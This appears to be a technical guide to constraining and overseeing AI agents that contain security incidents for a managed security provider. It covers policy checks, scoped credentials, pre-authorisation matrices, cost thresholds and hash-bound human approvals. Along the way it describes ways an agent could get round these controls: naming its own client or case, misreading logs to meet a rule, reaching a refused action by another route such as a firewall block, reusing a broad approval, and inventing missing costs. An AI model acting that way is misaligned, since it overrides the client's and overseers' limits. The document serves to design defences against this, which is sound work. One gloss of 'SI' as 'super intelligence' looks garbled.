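Suppose the provider's monitoring finds one of the clinic's AWS access keys in a public code repository. The key belongs to a user called backup-upload, which a program uses to store nightly backups. The workflow for leaked keys may deactivate an access key in one account and may do nothing else. The case runs as follows:

1. The monitoring software opens a case and records the client, the AWS account number, the user and the key.
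2. The agent examines the evidence with read-only access. It concludes that the key is real and active, and asks for a tool that deactivates keys.
3. A policy check compares the request with the rules and the case record, and allows it.
4. A separate program, the credential broker, assumes the clinic's role with the clinic's external ID and the session policy below. AWS returns temporary credentials.
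5. The tool uses the credentials to set the key to inactive. The agent receives the result but never the credentials, which the broker has set to expire after 15 minutes, the shortest period AWS allows.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "iam:UpdateAccessKey",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/backup-upload"
  }]
}
```

The policy allows one command on one user in account 111122223333, which is still slightly too broad. UpdateAccessKey can activate a key as well as deactivate it, and AWS applies the permission to the user, who can have two keys. The policy check and the tool therefore have to restrict the agent to deactivating the intended key.

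| The agent asks to | Result | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate the leaked key | Allowed | |
| Deactivate the user's other key | Refused | The policy check only |
| Reactivate the leaked key | Refused | The policy check, and a tool that can only deactivate |
| Delete the leaked key | Refused | The policy check and the session policy |
| Create a new user | Refused | The policy check and the session policy |
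| Deactivate a key at the factory | Refused | The policy check, the session policy and the clinic's role, which has no power over the factory's account |

Such a narrow workflow leaves some of the intrusion untouched. If the intruder has already used the key to create another user, deactivating the key does not remove that user. The Ministry of Justice's playbook also calls for denying the original user all access, which this workflow cannot do. An analyst with wider permissions has to take these remaining steps, which may give the intruder more time. The provider could let the workflow deny that access, but a mistaken verdict would then block everything that signs in as the original user, including anything that uses the second key.

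### The policy check between the agent and its tools

The policy check is ordinary software that receives every request from the agent before a tool runs. It needs five inputs, and the agent should supply only two of them.

| Input | Where it comes from | Value in the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | The software that started the agent | 4172 |
| Client | The case record | The clinic |
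| Workflow | The case record | Leaked cloud key |
| Action | The agent's request | Deactivate an access key |
| Target | The agent's request | The key in the alert |

The check looks up the rules for the client and the workflow, and compares the target with the case record. It then allows the request, refuses it, or sends it to a person. If the check is down or finds no rule, the system should refuse the request and alert an analyst. If a missing rule counted as permission, a clerical omission would expand the agent's authority.

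The client identifier has to come from the case record for the same reason that the agent should not choose its own AWS external ID. Suppose the agent is working on the clinic's case, reads an old ticket about the factory, and writes "client: factory" in its request. If the check accepts this text, it applies the factory's rules and the broker fetches credentials for the factory's account, so every later control applies to the wrong client. If the identifier comes from the case record, the check rejects the request because a factory key does not belong in a clinic case.

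The software that starts the agent should also attach the case number and keep it fixed until the agent finishes, because an agent that could enter its own number could choose an open case at another client. The case record can list the wrong client if the monitoring software reads the client's name from the text of an alert. It is safer to identify the client by the connection on which the alert arrived, because each connection belongs to one tenant.

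NIST points to AuthZEN, an existing specification that gives these requests to an external policy check a standard format. It comes from the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards. With a common format, a provider could put one check in front of several agents, including agents bought from different companies.

#### The rule for 02:10

For the stolen session at the accountancy firm, the provider could write the following rule.

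**Allow the agent to revoke sessions** if all of these are true:

- the case is open, its workflow is "stolen session", and its record names the accountancy firm
- the target is the account in the alert, and that account exists in the firm's tenant
- the sign-in log shows a device and a country that the account has never used
- the firm has agreed to revocation without a phone call, and the account is not on its exclusion list
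- the agent has not already revoked this account's sessions in this case

**Send the request to an analyst** if the agent asks to disable the account, or to revoke its sessions again.

**Refuse** everything else, including any action on another account, computer or client.

At 02:10 all five conditions hold, so the agent revokes the finance account's sessions. If an intruder with the password signs in again at 02:14, the agent cannot keep revoking sessions indefinitely, and an analyst decides whether to disable the account.

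The check should read the sign-in log rather than the agent's summary of it, or the agent could meet the evidence condition by misreading the log. Even then, an action can pass the check when the user is not an intruder, because the check only confirms that the action fits the rule.

The firm also depends on the check more than the clinic does. AWS would reject a request about the wrong user even if the check failed, because the session policy names one user. In Microsoft 365, the agent's permission to revoke sessions covers everyone at the firm, so only the provider's check limits the agent to the finance account. An intruder who stole the agent's token could bypass the check and sign out the whole firm, but could not reach the provider's other 199 clients if each has its own identity and credentials.

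### Standards for agent identity

Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reports that guidance from CISA and partner agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges. The details are not yet settled in official guidance.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project to build and document working examples with commercial products. They list security agents that "take or recommend" actions as a possible use case and note that the sensitivity of security data raises the risk. They also ask industry how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. A fixed workflow partly solves this problem by limiting the agent to actions chosen in advance, but unusual cases must then go to an analyst.

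The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the project's current term for AI). NIST has not yet published the planned practice guide.

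The guide may also not fully cover agents run by a provider. Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A provider's agent fits neither category well, because the client trusts it but does not run it.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by its threat-modelling specialists, answered a separate NIST inquiry about agent security in March 2026. Microsoft says its release of Entra Agent ID includes ready-made Conditional Access policies for agents that act without a user, and one that blocks agent identities flagged as high-risk. These policies control whether an agent identity can get access at all, so the provider still has to write the rule that lets the agent sign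 out one user at the accountancy firm and nobody else.

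## Deciding in advance which actions need no approval

Pre-authorisation is a client's agreement, given before any incident, that the provider may take certain actions without asking. The agent may revoke the finance account's sessions at 02:10 partly because the accountancy firm has already agreed that nobody needs to phone first. This saves the time spent finding someone who can approve the action, but the client accepts that some pre-authorised actions will disrupt its own staff.

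Some services let clients pre-authorise actions more precisely than others. If a service can only act on everything without approval or always ask first, a client that wants sessions revoked quickly must also let the service isolate its file server without asking.

### One mode for every action

Before Sophos starts work, the client or its provider chooses one of three "Threat Response Modes". The service description of October 2026 defines them as follows:

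- Authorize: Sophos takes response actions and tells the client afterwards.
- Collaborate: Sophos investigates but needs written consent before it takes a response action. It may still run remote queries and collect evidence.
- Notify Only: Sophos investigates and gives advice, and the client does the containment.

The chosen mode covers every response action, so the accountancy firm can't choose Authorize for revoking sessions and Collaborate for disabling accounts. However, according to Sophos' *MDR setup*, a client can turn off Live Response, the remote access tool, for a group of sensitive devices. Sophos lists isolation as a separate action, so this setting may not prevent it.

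A client in Collaborate mode can also tick a box that lets Sophos act as if the client were in Authorize mode when nobody acknowledges its calls. Sophos tries up to three contacts in turn. The terms require "reasonable attempts" to reach all of them but set no time limit, so adding a contact makes an answer more likely but lengthens the wait if nobody answers. The permission applies only when nobody acknowledges the calls, so a contact who answers but must check with a partner could delay containment longer than one who doesn't answer.

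Sophos decides whether to phone a client based on how severe it judges the case to be. Its staff always phone about critical cases. For high-severity cases, which include account compromise, they phone if they need authorisation or have not contained the threat. For medium cases they only send an email or update the case record, so a request for consent could go unread until morning. Clients agree to make reasonable efforts to acknowledge high and critical cases within 60 minutes, but an intruder could email new bank details to the firm's customers in that time.

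### Choosing by action

Secureworks lets clients of its Taegis service decide for each action whether analysts must ask first. Secureworks' *Proactive Response Actions Overview* states that, by default, analysts need explicit permission before they isolate a computer, block an IP address, disable a user or revoke sessions. A client can pre-authorise some actions for threats that an analyst considers critical. According to Secureworks' *Authorize and Enable Proactive Response Actions*, an administrator must turn on the feature as a whole and then enable each action. Analysts still have to ask before taking any action that the administrator has not enabled.

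Secureworks lets clients pre-authorise actions that include isolating computers, disabling users, forcing password resets and disabling AWS access keys. It does not list session revocation, although disabling a user also revokes that user's sessions. The accountancy firm could therefore let Secureworks disable the finance account at night without a call, but apparently could not pre-authorise the milder step of signing it out. A client should check that the mildest useful action is on the list before pre-authorising a harsher one.

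The wording also matters for AI agents. Secureworks describes actions that an analyst has judged necessary, so a client that agreed to this may not have agreed to let an agent make that judgement. Sophos's definition of a response action, by contrast, already includes automated systems. A provider that plans to use an agent should say so in the pre-authorisation.

Trend Micro's analysts never need approval for a few actions, including linking alerts to an incident and adding exceptions to detection rules. Adding exceptions carries some risk, because a mistaken one could stop the product from flagging an intruder. The client can have requests for other actions approved automatically, choosing from two groups called Critical and Recommended. The Critical group includes isolating a computer, ending a process and signing a user out. Despite its milder name, the Recommended group includes running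 scripts and remote commands on the client's computers, which can change far more than isolation does.

Customers of Microsoft's Defender Experts for XDR can't set permissions for individual actions. They first choose a permission level. The default lets Microsoft's analysts investigate and give guidance, while the level Microsoft recommends lets them respond directly. Once a customer allows direct response, the analysts can take any action in scope on any device or user that the customer has not excluded, according to Microsoft's *Understanding managed response*. If the firm wants Microsoft to delete phishing emails from the finance mailbox but never to disable the account, it can't have both, because excluding the finance user rules out all action on that user.

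### Filters and exclusion lists

An exclusion list names the computers and accounts on which the provider may not act without asking. A filter identifies them by a rule instead, such as "any computer tagged as critical".

In Taegis, every relevant computer and user is eligible for a pre-authorised action if the client sets no filter. According to Secureworks' *Configure Endpoint Proactive Response Policy Using Tags*, the client can limit which computers are eligible by tagging either the ones that analysts must leave alone or the ones they may isolate. If a client tags only the exceptions and forgets to tag a new production server, analysts may isolate that server without calling first. If it tags only approved computers, analysts must call before isolating the untagged server, but they must also call before isolating a new, untagged laptop that is spreading malware.

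The client is responsible for keeping the tags correct, because analysts don't know what a new computer is for. When a tagged computer faces a critical threat, Secureworks phones the client, gets permission, removes the tag and acts. The client then has to restore the tag, or the computer stays unprotected from mistaken containment.

Exclusions can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove them. Rapid7 lets clients of its Active Response service exclude users and computers from quarantine, and gives the domain controller, which handles sign-ins, as its example. According to Rapid7's *Prepare your Exclude Lists*, the software checks only the most recent 1,000 entries in each list. Once a list grows longer than that, the oldest entries stop applying, and a careful client's domain controller is probably among them. In *Upgrade to Active Response*, Rapid7 tells clients with lists from the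 older version to enter them again. In Microsoft's setup screens, pressing "Skip" discards the exclusions the customer has just added.

Rapid7 addresses this with an end-to-end test. An adviser tries to quarantine test users and computers and confirms that the exclusions work. A provider could repeat the test after every upgrade.

Trend Micro allows up to 2,000 computers to be excluded from each action, so a client can protect a server from isolation and still allow malware scans on it. The exclusion applies wherever in the console someone triggers the action, so analysts don't have to remember to check a list. Alert Logic suggests excluding the security team's own computers, so that an automated response can't lock out the people who would have to reverse it.

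Kaspersky lets a provider accept its recommended responses automatically for all tenants or only for selected ones. The "all" option includes tenants the provider creates later, so a new client would start with automatic containment even if it had not agreed to it. With the "selected" option, automatic acceptance is off for new tenants at the start.

### Adding evidence and the hour

Field Effect's *Response Policies* describes four levels, from Off (the default) to Aggressive. They differ mainly in how strong the evidence must be to justify action. Under Limited, analysts act manually on confirmed or high-confidence threats. Balanced adds more automated action, such as locking high-risk cloud accounts. Under Aggressive, the platform may restrict common administrative tools such as PowerShell because intruders often abuse them.

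Deepwatch's Response Intent Matrix lets clients combine more conditions. In its published example, an ordinary employee's account with a high risk score has its password reset and its sessions revoked. An analyst approves these actions during business hours, and the system takes them without approval at night and at weekends. For executives and company servers, the example allows only monitoring, at all hours.

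| Service | Choice by action | Choice by computer or user | Choice by hour | Without pre-authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | None | Live Response can be off for some devices | None listed | Written consent, or advice only |
| Secureworks | Each action | Filters and tags | None listed | Permission each time |
| Microsoft Defender Experts | None | Excluded groups | None listed | Guidance only |
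| Trend Micro | Critical and Recommended actions | Selected computers, and exclusions for each action | None listed | Email approval each time |
| Deepwatch | Each action | Groups of users and computers | Business hours, nights, weekends | No response |

### A matrix for the accountancy firm

The provider can write a similar matrix for the accountancy firm and enforce it through the policy check, even if the security product offers only one mode. The provider first needs to define its grades of evidence in terms that software can check against the logs.

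For accounts, a new device and a new country together count as strong evidence. The evidence is very strong if the logs also show something an intruder would do, such as creating a mailbox rule that hides replies. For computers, the evidence is strong if a known intrusion tool is running, and very strong if the tool has also started to encrypt files or reach other computers. Anything weaker goes to an analyst, who must ask the firm before containing anything.

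| Action | Asset | Evidence needed | Weekdays, 08:00 to 18:00 | All other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke sessions | Any staff account | Strong | Agent | Agent |
| Disable an account | Ordinary staff account | Very strong | Ask the firm | Analyst |
| Disable an account | Finance account | Very strong | Ask the firm | Ask the firm, then analyst after 15 minutes |
| Isolate a computer | Laptop | Strong | Agent | Agent |
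| Isolate a computer | File server | Very strong | Ask the firm | Ask the firm, then analyst after 15 minutes |
| Anything else | Any | Any | Ask the firm | Ask the firm |

"Agent" means the agent may act alone. "Analyst" means one of the provider's analysts may decide without calling the firm. At 02:10 the evidence is strong, so the agent revokes the sessions. If the intruder signs in again and creates a rule to hide replies, the evidence becomes very strong. An analyst then phones the firm's contacts and may disable the finance account if 15 minutes pass without a decision. The 15 minutes keep running if a contact answers but can't decide.

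Other clients need different entries. The clinic's front-desk computer is idle at night, so the agent can isolate it then, but if patients are waiting, somebody should ask the clinic first. The factory runs a night shift, so isolating its production server requires a phone call first at any time of day.

Writing 200 matrices from scratch would make errors likely. The provider can instead write one standard matrix and record only the entries that a client changes. When the provider later widens the standard matrix, each client has to agree to the new entries, because the earlier agreement didn't cover them.

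### When acting is cheaper than asking

A simple formula can help fill in the matrix. Let p be the chance that the intrusion is real, L the loss from waiting for a person to approve containment if it is, and C the cost of a wrongful containment.

If the agent acts at once, it causes avoidable harm only when the intrusion isn't real. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If the agent waits, the delay causes harm only when the intrusion is real, and the expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

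(1 − p) × C < p × L

C < p × (C + L)

p > C / (C + L)

The same rule appears in medicine, where a doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed disease. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) contains the same short proof and describes the rule as a standard result in decision theory.

The thresholds can differ widely, as two invented cases show. For a laptop, suppose wrongful isolation costs $200 in lost work, and waiting during a real intrusion costs $19,800 because malware spreads from it. The threshold is 200 / 20,000, or 1%. For the factory's production server, suppose wrongful isolation costs $60,000 in lost output, and waiting during a real intrusion costs $20,000. The threshold is 60,000 / 80,000, or 75%. If an agent estimates a 50% chance of intrusion on each machine, it should isolate the laptop but ask for approval before isolating the server.

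A 1% threshold means that 99 wrongful isolations, at $200 each, cost as much as one delayed response. Every provider should set its threshold well above 1%, because staff who repeatedly lose the use of their laptops for no reason will stop trusting the provider, and the $200 doesn't include that loss of trust.

The hour of day matters mostly because it changes L, the cost of waiting. Suppose that wrongly disabling the finance account costs $8,000, mainly because payroll doesn't run. During office hours the firm answers in five minutes, so waiting costs perhaps $500 and the threshold is 94%. At night the wait could last until seven in the morning and cost $24,000, which lowers the threshold to 25%. The matrix therefore allows an analyst to act at night without calling the firm, even on evidence that would require a call during office hours.

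#### When nobody will answer in time

Isolating the production server stops output even when the intruder is real. The formula can leave out this loss because a competent reviewer would order the same isolation after the wait, so the factory would lose that output either way.

That reasoning fails if nobody answers until the damage is done. The choice is then between isolating the server now and never isolating it, and the factory pays for the stoppage only if the agent acts. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a model that weather forecasters use for this kind of choice. The threshold for acting is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If the stoppage costs $60,000 and an unchecked intrusion would cost the factory $240,000, the threshold for isolating the server falls from 75% to 25%.

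The agent shouldn't isolate a server if the downtime would cost more than the intrusion, even when it is certain the intrusion is real. Lee, Fan and colleagues reached the same conclusion for intrusion detection systems in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. They recommended logging an attack without responding to it when the response would cost more than the damage.

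### Where the formula can go wrong

#### The reviewer may be wrong

The formula assumes the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the factory's reviewer approves one in five unnecessary isolations and refuses one in ten necessary ones, and that refusing a necessary isolation costs the full $240,000. Isolating the server at once costs $60,000 whether or not the intrusion is real. Asking first costs an average of $96,000 if it is real and $12,000 if it isn't. The two options have the same expected cost when p, the probability that the intrusion is real, is 57%, so allowing for the reviewer's mistakes lowers the threshold for isolating without approval from 75% to 57%.

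A reviewer who approves everything only adds delay, since the agent would have taken the same actions sooner. This is a reason to improve the review. A provider should know how often its reviewers reject actions before it counts them as a safeguard.

Asking for approval also takes people's time. Doctors face a similar choice between doing nothing, ordering a test and starting treatment. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces a two-threshold model of this choice to work by Pauker and a colleague in 1980. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, tests if it is between the two, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one.

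If a phone call at night costs $160 in staff time and the reviewer is again always right, asking about the production server is better than ignoring the alert once p exceeds 0.1%. The server's threshold for acting alone stays at about 75%. For the laptop, the call costs nearly as much as the mistake it would prevent, so the threshold for acting alone drops from 1% to 0.2%.

#### Nobody knows L exactly

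The loss from waiting, L, depends on what the intruder intends and how quickly he works. If L for the production server could be anywhere from $5,000 to $200,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 92% down to 23%, and the formula is little help with a range that wide. The laptop is an easier case because even if its L is only a tenth of the estimate, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%, and an agent that is 90% sure should still isolate it.

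Lee and colleagues warned that trying to quantify every cost usually produces misleading results, and recommended comparing relative sizes instead. In their scheme, a firewall scores 5 for importance, a mail server 4 and a Windows workstation 1. They also suggested estimating C by treating a wrongful response as a denial-of-service attack on the same system, because a legitimate user loses access in both cases. Many clients already have some idea of what an outage costs them, which makes C easier to estimate than L.

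The formula is therefore most useful for sorting actions into those where a mistake would clearly do little harm, those where it would clearly do serious harm, and those the client has to debate. A threshold of 74.9% would imply false precision.

#### The agent's confidence may not mean what it says

If an agent reports 90% confidence, it should be right in about nine out of ten such cases. This accuracy matters only near the threshold for acting. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability forecasts, measures the cost of a wrong probability, which arises only when the wrong and true figures call for different actions. Suppose the agent reports 90% and the true chance is 60%. For the laptop, both figures are far above the 1% threshold, so the error costs nothing. For the production server, they fall on opposite sides of the 75% threshold, so the agent isolates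 the server. The expected cost is $24,000, compared with $12,000 for waiting.

Language models can also fail to act on their own estimates. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on choices with a penalty for each of two possible errors, for which the formula above gives the right answer. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then gave it the same evidence with the penalties and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the penalties also shifted that probability by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond ordinary random variation.

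The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers note that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent. Training helped considerably, but it is simpler for a provider to ask the agent for a probability without mentioning C or L and have the policy check compare the answer with the threshold, since ordinary software does this arithmetic reliably.

The policy check should also stop the agent from acting without approval when a client's costs are missing, because the agent might otherwise invent them. In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of the problems. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

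A provider can establish whether the probability is accurate only by comparing the agent's verdicts with what turned out to be true. Vendors' confidence figures are a poor substitute. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) claims that Defender disrupts ransomware only when confidence that an attack is under way exceeds 99.99%. But the attack could be real and Defender could still contain the wrong person's account. The p in the formula has to be the probability that an intruder controls the particular account or computer to be contained.

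### Excluding the servers that intruders want

Clients tend to exclude their most important servers from pre-approved isolation because isolating one by mistake is so expensive. The objection is that intruders want those servers most, so the exclusions limit containment where intruders can do the most harm.

Microsoft reports that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. Microsoft sells a containment product for these servers, and a 2026 Microsoft article applies the 78% to high-value assets in general, so the figure is imprecise. The underlying reasoning is still sound, because a domain controller stores password data for every user in the network and can reach most of its computers. An intruder who controls one can encrypt hundreds of computers in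 minutes, while an analyst is still phoning for approval to act.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions because excluding a group of devices also affects automated investigation. A client that only meant to prevent isolation may therefore lose some of its detection.

The best reply is to exclude the server from full isolation but keep milder actions available. Microsoft does this itself. Its documentation, as quoted in trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, limits automatic full isolation to end-user workstations. For domain controllers, Defender uses what Microsoft calls granular containment, which is meant to block the intruder's activity while the server keeps handling sign-ins.

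Microsoft's account of an Akira ransomware attack on a manufacturer shows why the milder action has to cover the domain controller too. The intruder had taken over an administrator's account and used it to create two more on the domain controller. When he tried to run the ransomware there, Defender contained the administrator's account, one of the new accounts and the computer he was connecting from. He then signed in to the domain controller with the remaining new account and began encrypting other machines over the network. Defender contained that account and applied granular containment to the domain controller, which Microsoft says blocked the encryption on every targeted device that Defender protected. If the manufacturer had excluded the domain controller from every action, the intruder could have switched to another account each time Defender blocked one.

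Granular containment also lowers the threshold. If a wrong action costs the factory $3,000 instead of $60,000, and waiting still costs $20,000, the threshold falls from 75% to 13%. The evidence may also be stronger on such a server. In Microsoft's example, a remotely created task runs a tool that copies the password database. Administrators have legitimate reasons to create tasks remotely and to copy the database, but on a domain controller where the combination is unusual, Defender treats it as preparation for theft.

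This reply depends on the product being able to contain a server partially, and on that containment working as the vendor claims. Microsoft has a preview feature that lets a client specify which remote actions Defender may take on a critical server. The client sets these limits when it installs the software and can't change them afterwards, so an intruder can't loosen them, but neither can the client during an attack. The factory would therefore need to decide before installation whether to permit isolation at all. If it wants isolation available as a last resort, it should permit it in the software and use the provider's matrix to require a phone call first.

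## Asking a person to approve an action

When the policy check sends a request to a person, the action waits until someone has read the request, looked at the evidence and decided. For example, the agent might find a suspicious program on a laptop in the factory's planning office but have too little evidence to isolate the laptop without approval.

### From request to decision

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an approval process for AI agents that work on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. In one example, an alert reports errors in a payment service and the agent proposes a restart. A gateway between the agent and its tools suspends the command. It shows an engineer the exact command, a preview of what would change, and who asked for the restart and why. If the engineer approves, the gateway forwards the command. The paper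 presents a design and reports no measurements.

A provider can handle the factory's laptop in the same way. The agent submits the action, the target and its reason, and the provider's software adds the client and case number. Isolating a laptop has no preview, so the software should also look up who uses the laptop, what work would stop, and how to release it from isolation.

Most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that in 31 of them the user had approved a command without being able to see its effect. An analyst who sees only "isolate" and a device number can't tell whether the device is an office laptop or the computer that runs a production line.

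Reviewers also need evidence they can check quickly. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports at a university's security operations centre. At first the analysts wouldn't accept its findings even when they were correct, and one repeated every query by hand. They became much more willing to use the agent once it attached screenshots of the original sources, which its text-only model could not have made up. Only three tickets came before the change, so the evidence for this effect is mostly what the researchers saw while working there.

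#### Who may approve

The provider's analyst can recognise an intrusion, but an analyst who covers 200 clients will often lack local knowledge that a client's contact has, such as what the factory's laptop is for. This kind of knowledge helped at the university, where the agent was unsure about 15 alerts for a tunnelling service that intruders can use. The analysts closed them as harmless because students there often set up such tunnels.

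One analyst's approval is probably enough for the laptop. For the production server, the provider could require both the analyst and the factory's contact to approve, although each extra approver makes the wait longer. The approval tool has to support this, and Azure Lighthouse doesn't, because nobody at the client can be an approver.

An analyst can prove who they are by signing in to the provider's console with a second factor. Identifying a client's contact at home in the middle of the night is harder. The provider should phone a number that the client registered beforehand, never one that appears in the case. Both sides should have a code word, because an intruder could also phone the client and pretend to be the provider. Email is a poor way to ask about a stolen account, because the intruder may be reading the mailbox and could answer the request.

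#### Refusal and silence

If the analyst refuses, the agent may try to get the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that coding agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission. An agent that can't isolate the laptop might block its address at the firewall, which has much the same effect. The policy check should therefore apply a refusal to every containment action on that laptop until a person reopens the question.

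The provider also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers the request. For the laptop, the request could pass to a second analyst after five minutes. If nobody at the provider or the client responds, the agent should do nothing unless the client has agreed otherwise. Sophos, for example, lets clients authorize action when nobody acknowledges a call.

### Why an approval covers one action

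Suppose the analyst approves isolating the laptop, and the provider's software records "isolation approved" for the case. Ten minutes later the agent finds a trace of the same program on the factory's production server and asks to isolate that too. The software finds an approval on the case and lets the command run. The factory stops, although nobody agreed to isolate the server.

To prevent this, Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from some text, and any change to the text produces a different fingerprint. The process has three steps:

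1. When the agent asks to isolate the laptop, the gateway calculates the hash of the whole command, including the client and the device.
2. When the analyst approves, the gateway stores that hash with the approval.
3. Just before a command runs, the gateway calculates its hash again and refuses the command if no valid approval has the same one.

The command for the server names a different device, so its hash doesn't match and the agent has to make a new request. Some coding tools, including GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, let users approve an action once, for a whole session, or for longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. A session-long approval for "isolate a computer" would permit the mistake at the factory.

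A hash fixes the text of a command but not everything the command refers to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. Containment has the same problem if the agent asks to isolate "all computers in the planning group" and somebody adds the production server to the group after the approval. Containment tools should take a list of devices, each identified by a unique number.

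Approvals also have to expire. At 02:20 an analyst might approve isolating the clinic's front-desk computer because nobody is using it. If the command doesn't run until 08:30, it could isolate the computer while patients are waiting, which the analyst might not have approved. Each approval should also work only once, or the agent could isolate the computer again after somebody has cleaned and released it.

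The time limit has to apply in the security product as well as in the gateway. Microsoft Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline computer for up to three days, so a command that the gateway sent within the 15-minute limit could still take effect on the third day. The provider has to cancel the pending command if the product allows it, or otherwise warn the reviewer about the delay.

### SENTINEL-RL

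*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system from Indiana University that asks for approval according to how serious an action is. The system looks for intruders who use stolen passwords to spread from one computer to others. An investigation starts when one computer makes more than 25 sign-ins within ten seconds.

A neural network summarises the recent sign-ins around that computer. A decision model, trained by trial and error, then chooses what to do next. It can query the security software on computers, the user directory, a threat intelligence service or the firewall, or it can finish with a verdict. It can give a verdict only if at least two sources support it. A language model writes the explanation for the analyst, and a second one, the critic, checks that enough evidence supports the proposed action.

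The system has three levels of permission:

| Level | Examples | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading logs, querying security software | Nothing, but the system logs it |
| Reversible containment | Quarantining an inbox | The critic accepts the reasoning |
| High-stakes or irreversible action | Disconnecting a computer, shutting down part of a network | An analyst clicks to approve |

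The paper is inconsistent about the middle level. Another passage says that no change to the infrastructure can run unless a person clicks to approve it, and quarantining an inbox would be such a change. A provider that adopted the design would have to choose which rule to follow.

Disconnecting a computer is also an odd example of an irreversible action, since one command usually reconnects it. The classification makes more sense if it reflects the lasting harm done before anyone reconnects it, such as the factory's lost output.

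Several other controls support the approval step. For each action it proposes, the agent must write a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click. Before containment, the system tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to see, for example, whether it would cut off the only DNS server. An append-only, cryptographically signed ledger records the state of the network, the version of the decision model, its confidence, the evidence and the time. An approval log records which analyst approved each action. Administrators have a kill switch that returns the system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute.

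Vallabhaneni and colleagues evaluated the system using 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, holding back the final eight days for the test. The records include real activity by a red team (people hired to act as intruders). About nine in every 100 events the system flagged were false alarms (precision 0.91), and it missed about 13 in every 100 red-team events (recall 0.87).

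In 100 timed runs, the system took a median of 6.33 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen. The language model spent 60% of that time writing the explanation. The measurement ends before the analyst has read anything, although the abstract describes it as a full cycle that includes human approval. The tests covered data loading, alert speed, detection and response time. They did not measure how often the critic catches a bad action, whether the reversal scripts work, or how well analysts decide, so they provide little evidence about the approval process itself.

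### What waiting costs

Intruders often act before a person can approve a response. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and services, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 had an average "breakout time", the time between first access and movement to another system, of 29 minutes. It says the fastest took 27 seconds and that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion in the same data, file theft began within four minutes of entry.

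Sophos allows clients 60 minutes to acknowledge an urgent case. If a client takes the full hour, an average intruder has time to reach a second computer and work there for half an hour. The intruder has even longer in practice, because breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, while the 60 minutes start only after Sophos has noticed the intrusion and called the client. Many contacts will answer much sooner, but they may need more time to decide the case after acknowledging it.

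A provider's own analysts can respond faster, but their review also takes time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes a simulation of 73 attack cases over two days under two main policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software immediately isolated the computer or account if a language model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts the model judged harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

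| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast as waiting for human approval but stopped about half as many attacks, partly because the model had closed alerts about real attacks. It also took two of its 16 daily actions against users or computers not involved in an attack. Requiring 95% confidence reduced this only to 1.3 of 14 daily actions. The simulated reviewers worked business hours, so real reviews at night could take longer.

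The lost attacks are a reason not to let the agent close alerts by itself. A provider can let the agent contain threats without approval and still have a person review the alerts the agent classifies as harmless.

### How carefully people review

Approval protects a client only if reviewers refuse bad requests. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information, makes reviewers less likely to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

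The most relevant experiment comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts from outside the company each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. Some analysts saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and others worked without them. Bono planted wrong verdicts among the agent's, each with a plausible reason.

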